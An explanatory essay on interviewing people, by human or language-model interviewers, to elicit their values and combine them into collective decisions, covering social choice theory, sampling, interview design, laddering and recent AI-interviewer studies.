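# Interviewing people about their values and combining the answers into collective decisions

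## Positions, values and the steps from interview to decision

Most groups decide by counting what their members want, but some start by interviewing them. An interviewer, who may be a person or a language model, asks each member why they favour an option and records the answer as a value. A procedure then combines everyone's values into one decision. Planners, market researchers and political scientists have worked on parts of this process for decades, and in 2024 a research team tried most of it on the question of how a chatbot should answer contested requests.

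Asking people why they hold a position can reveal a solution that bargaining over the positions misses. In one story, two men in a library quarrel over a window that one wants open and the other wants shut. They haggle over how far to open it but find no setting that suits them both. The librarian asks each of them why. One wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid the draught, so she opens a window in the next room. Roger Fisher and William Ury tell this story in their negotiation manual, *Getting to Yes*, which LitCharts summarises. They credit it to Mary Parker Follett, an early writer on management, in acknowledgements reproduced on the e-book platform Zhangyue.

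Suppose the two men had voted on whether to open the window. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* counts a vote for the first option as 1 and a vote for the other as −1, and under majority rule the sum decides the result. The two men's votes sum to 0, a tie. If a third reader who likes the window open also votes, the sum is 1, so the window opens and one man sits in the draught. The tally doesn't include the men's concerns about draughts and air, or the option of using the next room, which nobody had put on the ballot.

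### Positions, interests and values

Several terms are easy to confuse here. A *position* is what a person says should be done, such as opening the window. A *preference* compares options, such as wanting the window half open rather than shut. Fisher and Ury define *interests* as "needs, desires, concerns, and fears", as quoted on a University of Utah law school page about negotiation. Avoiding a draught is an interest. A *goal* is a state someone is trying to reach, such as having finished a book before closing time. A *rule* is an instruction people can follow without going back to the reasons for it, such as keeping windows shut from November to March.

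A *value* is a consideration that a person uses in choosing and cares about for its own sake, not only as a means to something else. The library story doesn't get as far as a value. If the librarian had also asked why the draught mattered, the man might have said that the old woman at his table feels the cold and will never complain, and that he tries to look out for people like her. Looking out for them is a value, and avoiding the draught is only a means to it.

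Fisher and Ury did not need to go that far, because a negotiator can stop once the interests suggest a deal. A review on the Iowa City Public Library's *Getting to yes* page retells their larger example, the Sinai peninsula, where Israel and Egypt were deadlocked while each insisted on total control. Israel's main interest was security and Egypt's was sovereignty. The Camp David accord gave Egypt the land and demilitarised crucial areas.

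The reviewer in *An Untenable Proposition* (1981) agreed that diplomats should consider their adversaries' interests, but thought that calling for innovation was much easier than working out an agreement. I think that objection has force, because the solution in the library example depended on there being a window in the next room. The University of Utah page uses two children who each want the whole of one sweet to show how arguing from positions leads nowhere. But if both children want to eat that sweet, asking them why will not help much either.

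Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, look below interests in a harder case. A user tells a chatbot that she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do. People bring slogans to that question ("pro-choice", or obedience to a religious leader) and one-word values such as freedom or tradition. When asked in interviews what they would look for in a good answer, participants gave a different kind of reply. One criterion was whether the answer encourages the girl to make her own choice without pressing an agenda on her. Another was whether it helps her find more experienced people in her life who could give her perspective. One answer could meet both criteria, but no answer could satisfy the opposing slogans. The researchers do not claim that this always happens. They concede that some questions are about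 power, with a winner and a loser, and for those they suggest voting or separate models for separate groups.

### Three accounts of a value

An interviewer has to know what to look for, and theorists disagree about that.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor sees values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. These criteria give people a language for judging their own options, for example as noble or drab. In the paper's example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend checks that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value. An interviewer who follows Taylor therefore asks about a real choice and what the person paid attention to while making it. People who use the same word for a value can pay attention to very different things. A talk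 with the same title as the paper, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, describes three honest people: one attends to whether a statement feels right in the body, another to whether listeners might take it too strongly, and a third to whether rigorous methods support it. The weak point is the line between instrumental and intrinsic criteria, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a bit vague. An interviewer who is keen to find a value could probably lead many people to describe instrumental criteria as intrinsic.

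*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarises the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which defines values as goals that hold across situations and focuses on how a person ranks them against one another. Someone with a better-paid job offer in another city and a partner who wants to stay probably cares about both advancement and the relationship, and the theory is concerned with which comes first. Schwartz places a fixed list of nineteen values on a circle, in four groups: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and opposite values conflict. The accompanying questionnaire has the same 57 items for everyone and produces numerical results.

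The remaining account comes from decision analysis, which structures hard choices so that people can compare the options. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Ralph Keeney separates fundamental objectives, the ends that give people a reason to care about a particular decision, from means objectives, which matter only because they serve those ends. The analyst keeps asking why each objective is important until the person answers that it simply is. In the library, "keep the window shut" would lead to "keep readers warm" and then perhaps to "protect readers' health". The analyst then looks for a way to measure each fundamental objective and asks how much of one the person would give up for more of another.

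The choice among these accounts affects the interview and much of what follows. Schwartz's list makes people easy to compare because they all answer in the same nineteen terms, but a value missing from the list cannot appear in the results. Taylor's approach lets people use their own terms, but somebody must then judge whether two descriptions refer to the same value. Keeney's objectives are specific to one decision and may need redoing for the next. Schwartz also treats values as holding across situations, while Klingefjord and colleagues regard them as highly contextual, so that a person who lives alone in a city and a parent of a large family may need different ones.

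### The steps, and where they came from

Whatever the account, the work falls into seven steps, each of which produces something that the next one needs.

| Step | What people do | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Case and sample | Organisers word the question and choose whom to ask | A question and a list of participants |
| Interview | An interviewer asks for a position and then what it serves | A transcript |
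| Record | The interviewer or an analyst condenses the transcript | A value record, in words or numbers |
| Check | The participant corrects the record, and organisers test it against the participant's choices | A confirmed, amended or rejected record |
| Merging | Organisers decide which records express the same value | A shorter list of distinct values and who holds them |
| Aggregation | Organisers apply a rule to the records, or to participants' judgments about them | One collective result, such as a ranking |
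| Decision | Whoever has the authority applies that result to the options | A chosen option, with reasons |

Klingefjord and colleagues carried out most of these steps with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. A chatbot interviewed the participants and wrote values cards, which are short records of what a person pays attention to when making a choice. The researchers merged duplicate cards, asked participants which of two values was wiser in a given context, and combined the judgments into a network they call a moral graph. They left training a model on the graph for later work, so their trial produced a collective result but not a decision.

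Most of the techniques involved are older than language models. Keeney and other decision analysts separated ends from means and asked people about trade-offs. Market researchers developed laddering, in which an interviewer repeatedly asks why an answer matters, to find out what a product's features mean to its buyers. Thomas Reynolds and Jonathan Gutman published a standard description of it in 1988. In the same year the political scientist James Fishkin proposed deliberative polling, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Interviewing many people in depth was expensive, because a skilled interviewer can hold only a few long conversations in a day and somebody must then read the transcripts. A language model can write follow-up questions based on what each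 participant has just said, for hundreds of people at once. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed their model to keep asking questions until it could state a value in the required format, and reported that this used about 35,000 tokens (word fragments) per participant.

### Why collect more than rankings?

An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes the records or judgments of many people and returns one collective result. With three voters, two options and ties allowed, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's counting method. But Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, only majority rule accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike and both options alike, and breaks a tie in the direction of a changed vote.

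Majority voting can fail to settle a choice among three options. Suppose the library can afford only one of better ventilation, better heating or longer opening hours. Reader 1 ranks them in that order. Reader 2 prefers heating, then hours, then ventilation, and Reader 3 prefers hours, then ventilation, then heating. Two of the three prefer ventilation to heating, two prefer heating to hours, and two prefer hours to ventilation. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the library picks, most readers would have preferred another.

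The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some cleverer rule could avoid this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his requirements in their now standard form:

- The rule copes with any combination of rankings that people might hold.
- It always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking agrees.
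- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences prevail whatever the others want.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with more than two options no rule meets all five conditions. One way around this is to stop requiring the rule to work for every possible combination of rankings. If the options can be placed on a common scale so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite point, the majority preferences of an odd number of voters don't form cycles. The encyclopedia entry cites a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues in which deliberation sometimes moved people's rankings towards this pattern.

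In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) disputes Arrow's restriction of collective decision rules to people's rankings of the options. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it meaningless to compare one person's utility with another's. Sen replies that such comparisons are possible and that using them avoids Arrow's impossibility result. Recording strength of preference is not sufficient, because the result still holds if each person scores the options on a private scale. The scores have to be comparable between people, though rough comparisons are often enough. For example, we can accept without exact measurement that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost.

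This is the main theoretical argument for asking people about more than their rankings, and Klingefjord and colleagues appeal to it. They believe that data about values could overcome the impasse, but they say that working this out is beyond their paper. The gap matters because Sen's result depends on comparing how well off people are, and a record that one man looks out for the frail while another values quiet concentration contains no such comparison. Recording several values per person may even make the problem harder. Arrow's theorem can apply to criteria as well as to people, so a single reader with three values can face the same difficulty. Interviews may do more good by adding options, which is how the librarian solved her problem. Arrow's framework leaves this out because it takes the list of options as fixed.

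Even when interviewers can get comparable information, someone still has to choose a rule for combining it. As an example, the three readers keep their earlier rankings but now have invented scores out of 10 for how well each would fare, on a shared scale where 5 is adequate.

| | Ventilation | Heating | Longer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Reader 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Reader 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
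| Total | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers below 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The circle has gone, but three reasonable rules now produce three different winners. Adding up the scores favours ventilation, looking after the worst-off reader favours longer hours, and leaving as few readers as possible below the adequate level favours heating. Sen expects this. When several rules satisfy a set of requirements, people have to add further requirements until one rule is left, without adding so many that they rule out every option. Adding up the scores requires gains and losses that can be compared between readers, protecting the worst-off requires levels that can be compared between readers, and counting readers below the adequate level requires only a shared line between adequate and inadequate. Organisers therefore do well to choose the rule before the first interview, so they can ask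 the questions it depends on.

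## Choosing the case, the participants and the interviewer

Organisers who have chosen an aggregation rule still have to decide what to ask about, whom to ask, and whether a person or a language model asks the questions.

### A general topic or a particular case

A library could open its interviews by asking "What matters to you in a public library?" or by describing a case. For example, one reader wants the window open in January, another at the same table is shivering, and the librarian has to do something. The general question covers many future decisions and lets people raise matters that nobody planned for, but it also invites generalities. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, quote the economist Truman Bewley's warning that abstractions lead people away from experience and into "speculations that may reflect only passing thoughts". They built a free tool that uses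 a language model to conduct interviews, and instruct the model to ask about particular events, people and places.

In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), a language model interviewed people in Germany about migration, using a broad opening. The researchers then sorted the answers by type of argument. Among supporters of every party, bare claims and evaluations made up 51–58% of the arguments, and anecdotes 9–11%. The broad opening may not be the reason, since no interviews started from a concrete case for comparison. Still, a bare claim is often just a position, and the interviewer has to do more to get from a position to a value.

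People may react to an incidental detail of a case. For example, a reader who wants the window shut in January may not care in July. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the same case, so that their answers are comparable, and then ask each person about a similar choice they have faced.

### Whom to ask

A representative sample shows how common a value is in a population, but it may include few or none of the people most affected by a decision. Suppose a town is considering closing a shopping street to cars, and 2% of residents work on that street. A random sample of 200 residents will contain four of these workers on average, with about a 2% chance of containing none. The town could recruit 40 more street workers separately. Street workers would then make up about 44 of 240 participants, or 18%, so the organisers must record how they recruited each person and shouldn't report the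 pooled percentages as the town's opinion.

Anthropic (2025) combined the two approaches in a pilot of its own AI interviewer. The company, which develops the Claude language models, interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce and added 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs because it considered AI's role in those fields contested.

The right number of interviews depends on their purpose. If one person in twenty holds a value, 60 random interviews have a 95% chance of including at least one person who does (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Estimating that 5% share to within two percentage points takes about 460 interviews. Both figures assume that the interviewer draws the value out of everyone who holds it. They also refer only to finished interviews, and many people don't finish. Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people to their migration interviews and could use only 571. They lost about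 a quarter because participants had to type in an identification number and the records could not be matched, which automatic linking would have prevented.

The largest AI-led project shows that a huge sample can still leave out most of the public. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. It invited people with Claude accounts, so it missed everyone who had never used Claude, and it acknowledges that active users had already found the product worthwhile. About 38,000 participants were from North America or Western Europe and about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic also used a language model to infer people's jobs from what they happened to mention, so it is hard to check which occupations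 the project reached.

A separate survey gives some idea of what a sample of users leaves out. Anthropic (2026) put closed questions to 51,993 Americans from an online panel and weighted the answers to match the census. Among people who never use AI, 70% worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. The survey included non-users but did not interview them, so it reveals little about the values behind their worry. A group with a limited budget could use a survey to estimate how many people hold each view, and interview a smaller sample to learn why.

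None of these Anthropic publications names a decision that the answers would settle, so participants had no particular outcome to influence. Anthropic says the interviews help shape how it builds Claude and that it shares what it learns with policymakers. People might think harder if their answers affected whether their own street was closed, or they might exaggerate, but we can't tell which from these projects.

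### How closely to script the interview

With a fixed script, everybody gets the same questions in the same words. This makes the answers easy to compare, but the organisers have to foresee what people will want to talk about. They don't have to do this if the conversation is completely free, but then a value may be missing from a transcript either because the person doesn't hold it or because it never came up.

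Most of the projects here use a semi-structured guide, which combines fixed core questions with follow-ups that the interviewer composes in response to each answer. The German migration interviews show what such a guide can add to a rating scale. On a scale from 1 (ease immigration) to 11 (restrict it), supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, gave fairly similar answers, averaging 5.2 and about 6.5. But social cohesion accounted for 19% of what SPD supporters brought up and only 9% of what FDP supporters did. In Anthropic's large project, many people first said they wanted AI to make them more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some talked about spending time with their families.

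However, the evidence for adaptive follow-ups is mixed. Geiecke and Jaravel describe an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues in which one AI interviewer adapted its follow-ups and another asked everybody the same ones. The adaptive version left participants more satisfied but did not produce richer answers on the researchers' measures. Organisers can also judge follow-ups by whether they produce records that better predict people's decisions.

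Follow-up questions also need a limit. Shortly before fieldwork, Wuttke and colleagues tried switching their interviewer from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-5 lost focus and asked so many follow-ups that interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. Anyone who changes the model should pilot the interview again, even if the guide stays the same.

### A person or a language model

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) compared human and AI interviewers in a small study in an online university seminar. Students were randomly assigned to a human or an AI interviewer, who asked the same questions about politics. The human interviewers were fellow students who had just watched a ten-minute presentation on interviewing. Research assistants checked every interviewer turn against the interviewing guidelines and counted an average of 72 violations per AI interview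 and 64 per human interview.

The students and the AI made different mistakes as interviewers. The students accounted for 94% of the failures to restate what a respondent had said. The AI accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up a surprising or unclear answer, although it had followed up well in earlier tests. Failing to follow up matters more when the aim is to record a value, because respondents often give their reasons in reply to a follow-up question. The AI was also more likely to praise respondents' answers, and the students were more likely to suggest answers to them.

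Answers averaged 52 words with the AI interviewer and 33 with the student interviewers, and coders rated their quality as similar. Respondents found the AI interviews less interesting and were less willing to repeat them, possibly because of trouble with the audio. None of these differences is reliable, because there were only six human and five AI interviews.

Geiecke and Jaravel used better-trained judges. Sociology PhD students graded 20 AI text interviews, with two graders per interview, on a scale where 1 meant the worst human expert, 3 an average one and 5 the best. The average grade was 2.95, and no interview got a 5. The correlation between the two grades was only 0.41, so one grade is a weak measure of an interview's quality.

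In a second exercise, eight sociology PhD students graded transcripts of human and AI interviews without being told which was which. They graded each transcript twice, once against what an expert could achieve in a text chat and once against what an expert could achieve in person.

| Interview | Graded against an expert in text chat | Graded against an expert in person |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
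| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Language model, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Language model, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The AI voice interviews scored highest on one standard and the face-to-face interviews on the other. Each average comes from 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so neither gap shows that one kind of interview was better. The four human interviewers were finishing or had recently finished doctorates. The graders worked from transcripts, which leave out much of what a person in the room might have picked up from a face or a tone of voice.

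In a larger trial by the same researchers, 43% of people who had just finished an AI interview said they would choose an AI again, 19% would rather have a human, and 38% didn't mind. They had to imagine the human interview they were comparing it with. Some felt able to speak without being judged, while one said the interview "felt like an interrogation".

A language model is the practical choice for interviewing hundreds of people or working in many languages. It makes sense to keep some human interviewers for people who cannot or will not talk to a machine, and for subjects likely to cause distress. The text interviewers in these trials ran on GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, which are now old. Newer models may do better, but the trouble with GPT-5 shows that they won't necessarily.

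### Voice or chat

In their 2026 study, Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a voice interview, a chat interview or a choice between the two. People who had to use voice dropped out more often, and most of those who could choose picked chat. 56% of voice users reported no difficulty giving answers, compared with 79% of chat users.

Voice interviews produced about twice as much material as chat interviews, with an average of 609 words per person against 300, and took less time. Chat answers got shorter after about the tenth turn. After trying both the interview and an ordinary questionnaire, many chat users said they would prefer the questionnaire next time. People who had chosen voice strongly preferred the interview.

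The word counts include only people who finished, and those who finished by voice were probably more comfortable talking to a computer. The voice and chat versions also ran on different models, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to speech. In the 2024 seminar trial, an observer noticed one typist concentrating so hard on writing good sentences that she did not elaborate. Speakers tended to think out loud, which may reveal reasons they would have edited out of a typed answer. Typing, though, lets people reread an answer before sending it.

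Offering both formats seems better than forcing people to use one. The organisers should record which format each person used, so that they don't conclude that one group is more thoughtful when its format just led people to say more.

### More words are not a more accurate record

These studies mostly measure how much people said, how detailed their answers were and how they felt about the conversation. An interview used for a collective decision has to record the person's values correctly, which a long and pleasant interview can fail to do.

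Geiecke and Jaravel randomly assigned 466 Americans to describe what makes their lives meaningful either in an AI interview or in open text boxes. The interviewed group wrote 460 words on average and the other group 190. But the two groups gave similar ratings when asked how well the text captured their views, averaging 3.58 and 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 4. The shorter answers may already have contained the main point, or people may be generous when they rate descriptions of themselves.

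Expert readers saw a bigger difference. Two sociology PhD students compared 20 pairs of texts and found the interview more informative in 75% of their judgments. The researchers had matched interviews with text-box answers by length rank, longest with longest, so the interview would usually have been the longer text in its pair. The students had no independent way to check whether what people said about their lives was accurate.

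In Anthropic's pilot, about 97% of participants rated the interview at least 5 out of 7 for capturing their thoughts. About 65% said they used AI mainly to work alongside them rather than to do tasks for them, but in the company's separate data on Claude conversations, only 47% of tasks fit that description. The two figures cover different people and count different things, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misreported, but it does show why participants' answers need checking even when they are satisfied with the interview.

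*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026), the largest randomised trial covered here, randomly assigned 1,800 people in a web survey to chatbots that asked them to elaborate and sorted their answers into categories during the conversation. The answers became more detailed and informative, but the respondents' experience was slightly worse. The chatbots sorted answers moderately well, but they put somewhat too many into categories that did not fit, because respondents tended to accept the categories the chatbot proposed. An interviewer that writes a value record and asks "Is that right?" could have the same problem. It is safer to ask what is wrong with the record or missing from it.

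### Length and cost

Most of these AI interviews were short. The German ones lasted about 10 minutes and Anthropic's pilot interviews 10 to 15. A longer interview leaves time for a second case and for considerations that don't come to mind at once, but it costs more and tires people, especially if they are typing.

The main costs per person are the participant's payment, the interviewer and the analysis. If organisers pay participants £12 an hour, a 15-minute interview costs £3 in payments and a 45-minute one costs £9. If they pay everyone they recruit and lose the same share of people as Wuttke and colleagues did in 2026, payments rise to about £5.50 per usable interview for the shorter length and £16.40 for the longer. A human interviewer adds wages for at least the length of the conversation.

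In Geiecke and Jaravel's design, the language model's cost grows faster than the number of questions because the software sends the model its instructions and the whole conversation so far before every new question. With *s* tokens of instructions and *t* tokens per exchange, the model processes about *ns + tn(n + 1)/2* tokens over *n* questions. If the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each exchange takes 100, ten questions require 25,500 tokens and thirty require 106,500, about four times as many. At that scale, the participant's time will often cost more than the model, though this depends on current prices.

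### Specifications for 15 and 45 minutes

The following limits are a starting point for a pilot. The short version stops at ten questions because chat answers began to get shorter at about that point.

| | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Participant's choice | Voice if the participant is willing, otherwise chat with a break |
| Core questions | 3: what should happen in the case, a similar choice the person has faced, and what would change their mind | 6: the same three, then a second case, the best consideration on the other side, and anything missed |
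| Follow-ups | Up to 2 per core question | Up to 3 per core question |
| Closing question | 1: what is wrong or missing in this summary? | The same |
| Maximum number of questions | 10 | 25 |

The interviewer should ask one question at a time. It moves on from a core question when the participant has given a reason and has nothing to add, when they still cannot answer after one rewording, or when the interviewer has used up its follow-ups. With two minutes left, the interviewer skips to the closing question. The interview ends after the closing question, or at once if the participant wants to stop.

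Software should enforce the limits, because models don't follow instructions perfectly. Geiecke and Jaravel told their model to ask only one question per message, but it sometimes asked more. They also gave the model code words to write when the software should close the chat and show a prepared message. In the interviews about meaning in life, the model had a code word for possible depression, which made the software show links to mental health services.

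Consent text should say what the answers can affect. Before its large project, Anthropic told people that it would use their responses for research and might publish them without identifying details. A group making a decision should also tell participants who will decide and whether the interviews bind them. For the library, the 15-minute version could read:

> We would like to interview you about whether the library should spend its money on ventilation, heating or longer opening hours. A language model, not a person, will ask the questions. The interview takes about 15 minutes. You can skip any question or stop at any time, and we will still pay you. Two members of staff will read your answers, and a language model will help them write a summary of what matters to you. You can correct or withdraw that summary. We will delete the transcript after one year. We will publish quotations only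 if you tick the box below, and we will remove your name and anything else that could identify you. The library committee will read the summaries before it votes on 12 May and take them into account, but it does not have to follow them. You can contact the library office if you have questions, would rather talk to a person, or want us to delete your answers.

For the longer interview, the organisers change the time to 45 minutes and explain how to take a break. If the participant uses voice, the organisers also say whether they keep the recording or only the transcript.

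## Questions that lead from a position to a value

An interviewer with time for only a few follow-up questions has to choose them well. When people are simply asked what matters to them in a decision, they leave out about half of it.

### What people leave out

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) ran three experiments with business students. The students listed every objective that mattered to them in a decision, such as choosing a business school. They then read a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked the ones that applied to them, and marked which of those they had already written down. The other ticked objectives were ones they recognised as their own but hadn't thought of.

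| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives listed unaided | Relevant objectives missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 56% |
| Business school (weekend students) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 54% |

Many of the missed objectives were important. In the second experiment, 35% of the students had failed to list the objective they ranked first a week later. The students in the third experiment were then choosing an internship, and had a week to think about their lists. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

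Some students may have ticked extra items to look thorough, but the internship students didn't rate everything as important. When the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, the students rated it only 2.9. A bigger limitation is that the master lists mix means with ends. One item on the internship list was a specific location, which a student might want only to be near family. The experiments show that people omit about half of the considerations they later accept as relevant, not that they omit half of their values. The researchers also didn't test whether the omissions led to worse decisions.

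Even a skilled interviewer doesn't draw out everything a person values. Bond and colleagues also describe how Keeney interviewed 12 executives at Seagate, a disk-drive manufacturer, about the aims of its new software company. He spent about an hour with each of them, prompted them with topics they had barely covered, and sent them their lists to correct. The combined list had 39 objectives, of which the average executive had named 14 (36%). The executives agreed as a group that the combined list was right, but they didn't tick it item by item, so some may not have cared about everything on it. Still, organisers should expect some of what a person cares about to come up first in someone else's interview.

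Asking people to check their answers does little by itself. In a later study, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney had 295 students list their objectives for an internship, then gave them a chance to add more. Students who were only told to review their lists added 0.55 objectives on average. Students who first read that people usually list less than half of their significant objectives, and that the missing ones are just as important, added 2.77. When the same message ended with a request for at least nine more, students added 4.87. They rated the additions as highly as their original objectives.

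Giving people examples can make them miss more of what matters to them. In another of the 2010 experiments, students who first saw four sample objectives missed 10.8 relevant ones, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. An interviewer at the library therefore shouldn't begin with "What matters to you, for example warmth or quiet?" It is better to let the reader answer first and then say, "Most people leave out about half of what matters to them the first time. Can you think of three more things?"

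The result is a longer list, but many of its items will still be means to other ends. The interviewer then has to find out what those ends are.

### Laddering

The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering* credits the method to Dennis Hinkle's 1965 doctoral thesis. Hinkle wanted to find the most abstract distinctions that people use to make sense of the world, because he thought people were least likely to give those up.

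In market research, Reynolds and Gutman's *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (1988) sorts the answers into attributes of a product, consequences for the buyer, and values. One woman in their study of salty snacks started from an attribute, that the chips were flavoured. She said their strong taste made her eat fewer, so she didn't get fat. That gave her a better figure, which gave her self-esteem.

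The procedure has three steps:

1. Get the person to draw a distinction. The interviewer can present three options and ask how two of them are alike and different from the third, or ask why the person prefers their first choice to their second.
2. Ask which side of the distinction the person prefers.
3. Ask "Why is that important to you?", and ask it again about each answer until the person reaches a value.

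Suppose a library user wants longer opening hours more than better heating. The interviewer asks what longer hours would give her that better heating would not, and she says she could come after work. When the interviewer asks why that is important, she says the library is the only quiet place where she can help her son with his reading. The interviewer asks why that is important too, and she says nobody had time to do that for her, and she wants to be a parent who has time. The two "why" questions have led from her view about opening hours to something she cares about for its own sake.

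Another reason to start with a case is that general comparisons can produce distinctions that don't lead to values. Reynolds and Gutman report that in a study of convenience restaurants, people who compared three restaurants came up with distinctions like hamburgers versus chicken. The researchers then had people compare the restaurants for a particular occasion. A mother might imagine stopping for lunch with her young children on the way home from shopping.

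People often can't say why something is important to them. The interviewer can then ask what would happen without it, for example "What would you do if the library went on closing at five?" Reynolds and Gutman call this negative laddering. They also warn that the questions become more personal as the interview moves up the ladder, and that people start to avoid them by changing the subject, restating an earlier answer or going quiet. The interviewer can ask what somebody else in that situation might feel, or make a note and return to the subject later. A third technique, which Reynolds and Gutman call the most dangerous, is to reveal something personal, usually made up, so that the respondent feels less inhibited. People who later found out that it was made up would have good reason to distrust both the interview and the decision, so a group that wants its members to accept the result shouldn't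 use this technique.

The snack ladder took five steps to reach self-esteem, but the 15-minute interview specified earlier allows only two follow-ups per core question, so its ladders must be short. An interviewer can make better use of the follow-ups by asking which consideration matters most and laddering only that one.

Laddering's popularity doesn't show that it finds what it is meant to find. More than twenty years after the 1988 paper, Phillips and Reynolds (2009), in *A hard look at hard laddering*, were still calling for work to validate both the conversational and the questionnaire versions. An advertiser studying what buyers associate with a chip may also find self-esteem a useful answer, but a group making a decision wants to know what its members would stand by, so the lower rung about eating less might be more informative.

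### Starting from wishes, and separating means from ends

Laddering usually starts from existing options, whereas in Keeney's value-focused thinking, people say what they want before they look at the options. *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (van der Veek, 2026) explains that options are only ways of achieving objectives, so people should work out what they care about before judging the options.

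The interviewer begins with a wish list. At Seagate, Keeney asked executives about any hopes, desires or plans they had for the new company and wrote down every statement that implied an objective. He then went through the people whom the company would affect, including customers, shareholders, society and the executives themselves. For a library, the questions might be:

- If money were no problem, what would you want this library to be like?
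- What would you want for the staff? For children? For people who never come in?
- What are you hoping to get out of this yourself?

Next, the interviewer keeps asking why each item is important, as in the earlier library example, to separate means objectives from fundamental ones. The same words can express either. Bond and colleagues point out that some people want to increase their knowledge so that they can earn more, while others enjoy knowing things.

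People can want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else, so it helps to ask a second question, such as "If you could have the pay rise without learning anything, would you still want to learn?" In the library, the interviewer could ask the man who wants the window shut whether he would still mind if it were open and nobody felt a draught. If he wouldn't, he wanted it shut only to avoid the draught. This test works less well when people can't imagine having one thing without the other.

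The means are still worth keeping because, as Bond and colleagues note, fundamental objectives help people judge options, while means objectives help them invent new ones. The librarian thought of opening a window in the next room because she knew that one man wanted fresh air, which is a means to comfort or health. Knowing only that he wanted comfort would have helped her less.

### The chatbot's four moves

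Klingefjord and colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, built a chatbot that asks people what they pay attention to when they choose, because people tend to answer a direct question about values with goals, rules or slogans. The chatbot has four moves, some of which it uses when another has failed.

| Move | When the chatbot uses it | A version for someone who wants cars off a shopping street |
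|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | Usually first | When you've had to make a choice like this, what did you pay attention to? |
| The good that a rule protects | The person gives a rule or slogan | You said streets are for people. What good thing does that make possible, and how can you tell when it's there? |
| Personal history | The person can't answer | Can you tell me about a time when you acted on that? What did you notice? |
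| Role models | The person can't think of a story | Who do you admire for the way they treat a street or a neighbourhood? What would they look for here? |

Before it writes a values card, the chatbot is supposed to check that the person cares about these things for their own sake.

This approach has an advantage over a chain of "why" questions because it asks for details of a choice rather than a justification. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people know what to look for only if they have regularly acted on a value, which makes it harder to claim one they picked up from a speech. That seems right, but it assumes that the details come from the person, and a language model can easily supply them.

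### Reacting to cases

The interviewer can also present new cases and watch where the person's judgment changes. In 2023, researchers introduced a method called GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a language model questions people about their preferences. In one version, the model makes up cases for them to judge. An interviewer could ask a resident who wants the street closed:

- Would you still close it if ambulances had to take a two-minute detour?
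- What if the shops lost a tenth of their customers?
- What changed your mind between those two cases?

The last question is essential because a judgment about a case is another position. Cases are especially useful for revealing conditions that people don't think to mention. Someone who calls for closing the street "no matter what" may turn out to support it only if the burden falls on drivers.

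Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, introduced in the University of Waterloo thesis *Deliberative Machines*, places more emphasis on reflection. A language model leads each person through a conversation that helps them work out how they want an AI system to behave. The method then produces a separate reward model for each person, which scores the system's behaviour by that person's standards. These models were more accurate and learned from fewer examples than models built without reflection, especially when people's values differed widely. But a reward model is hard for the person to read and correct, so a group using one would probably also want a written record.

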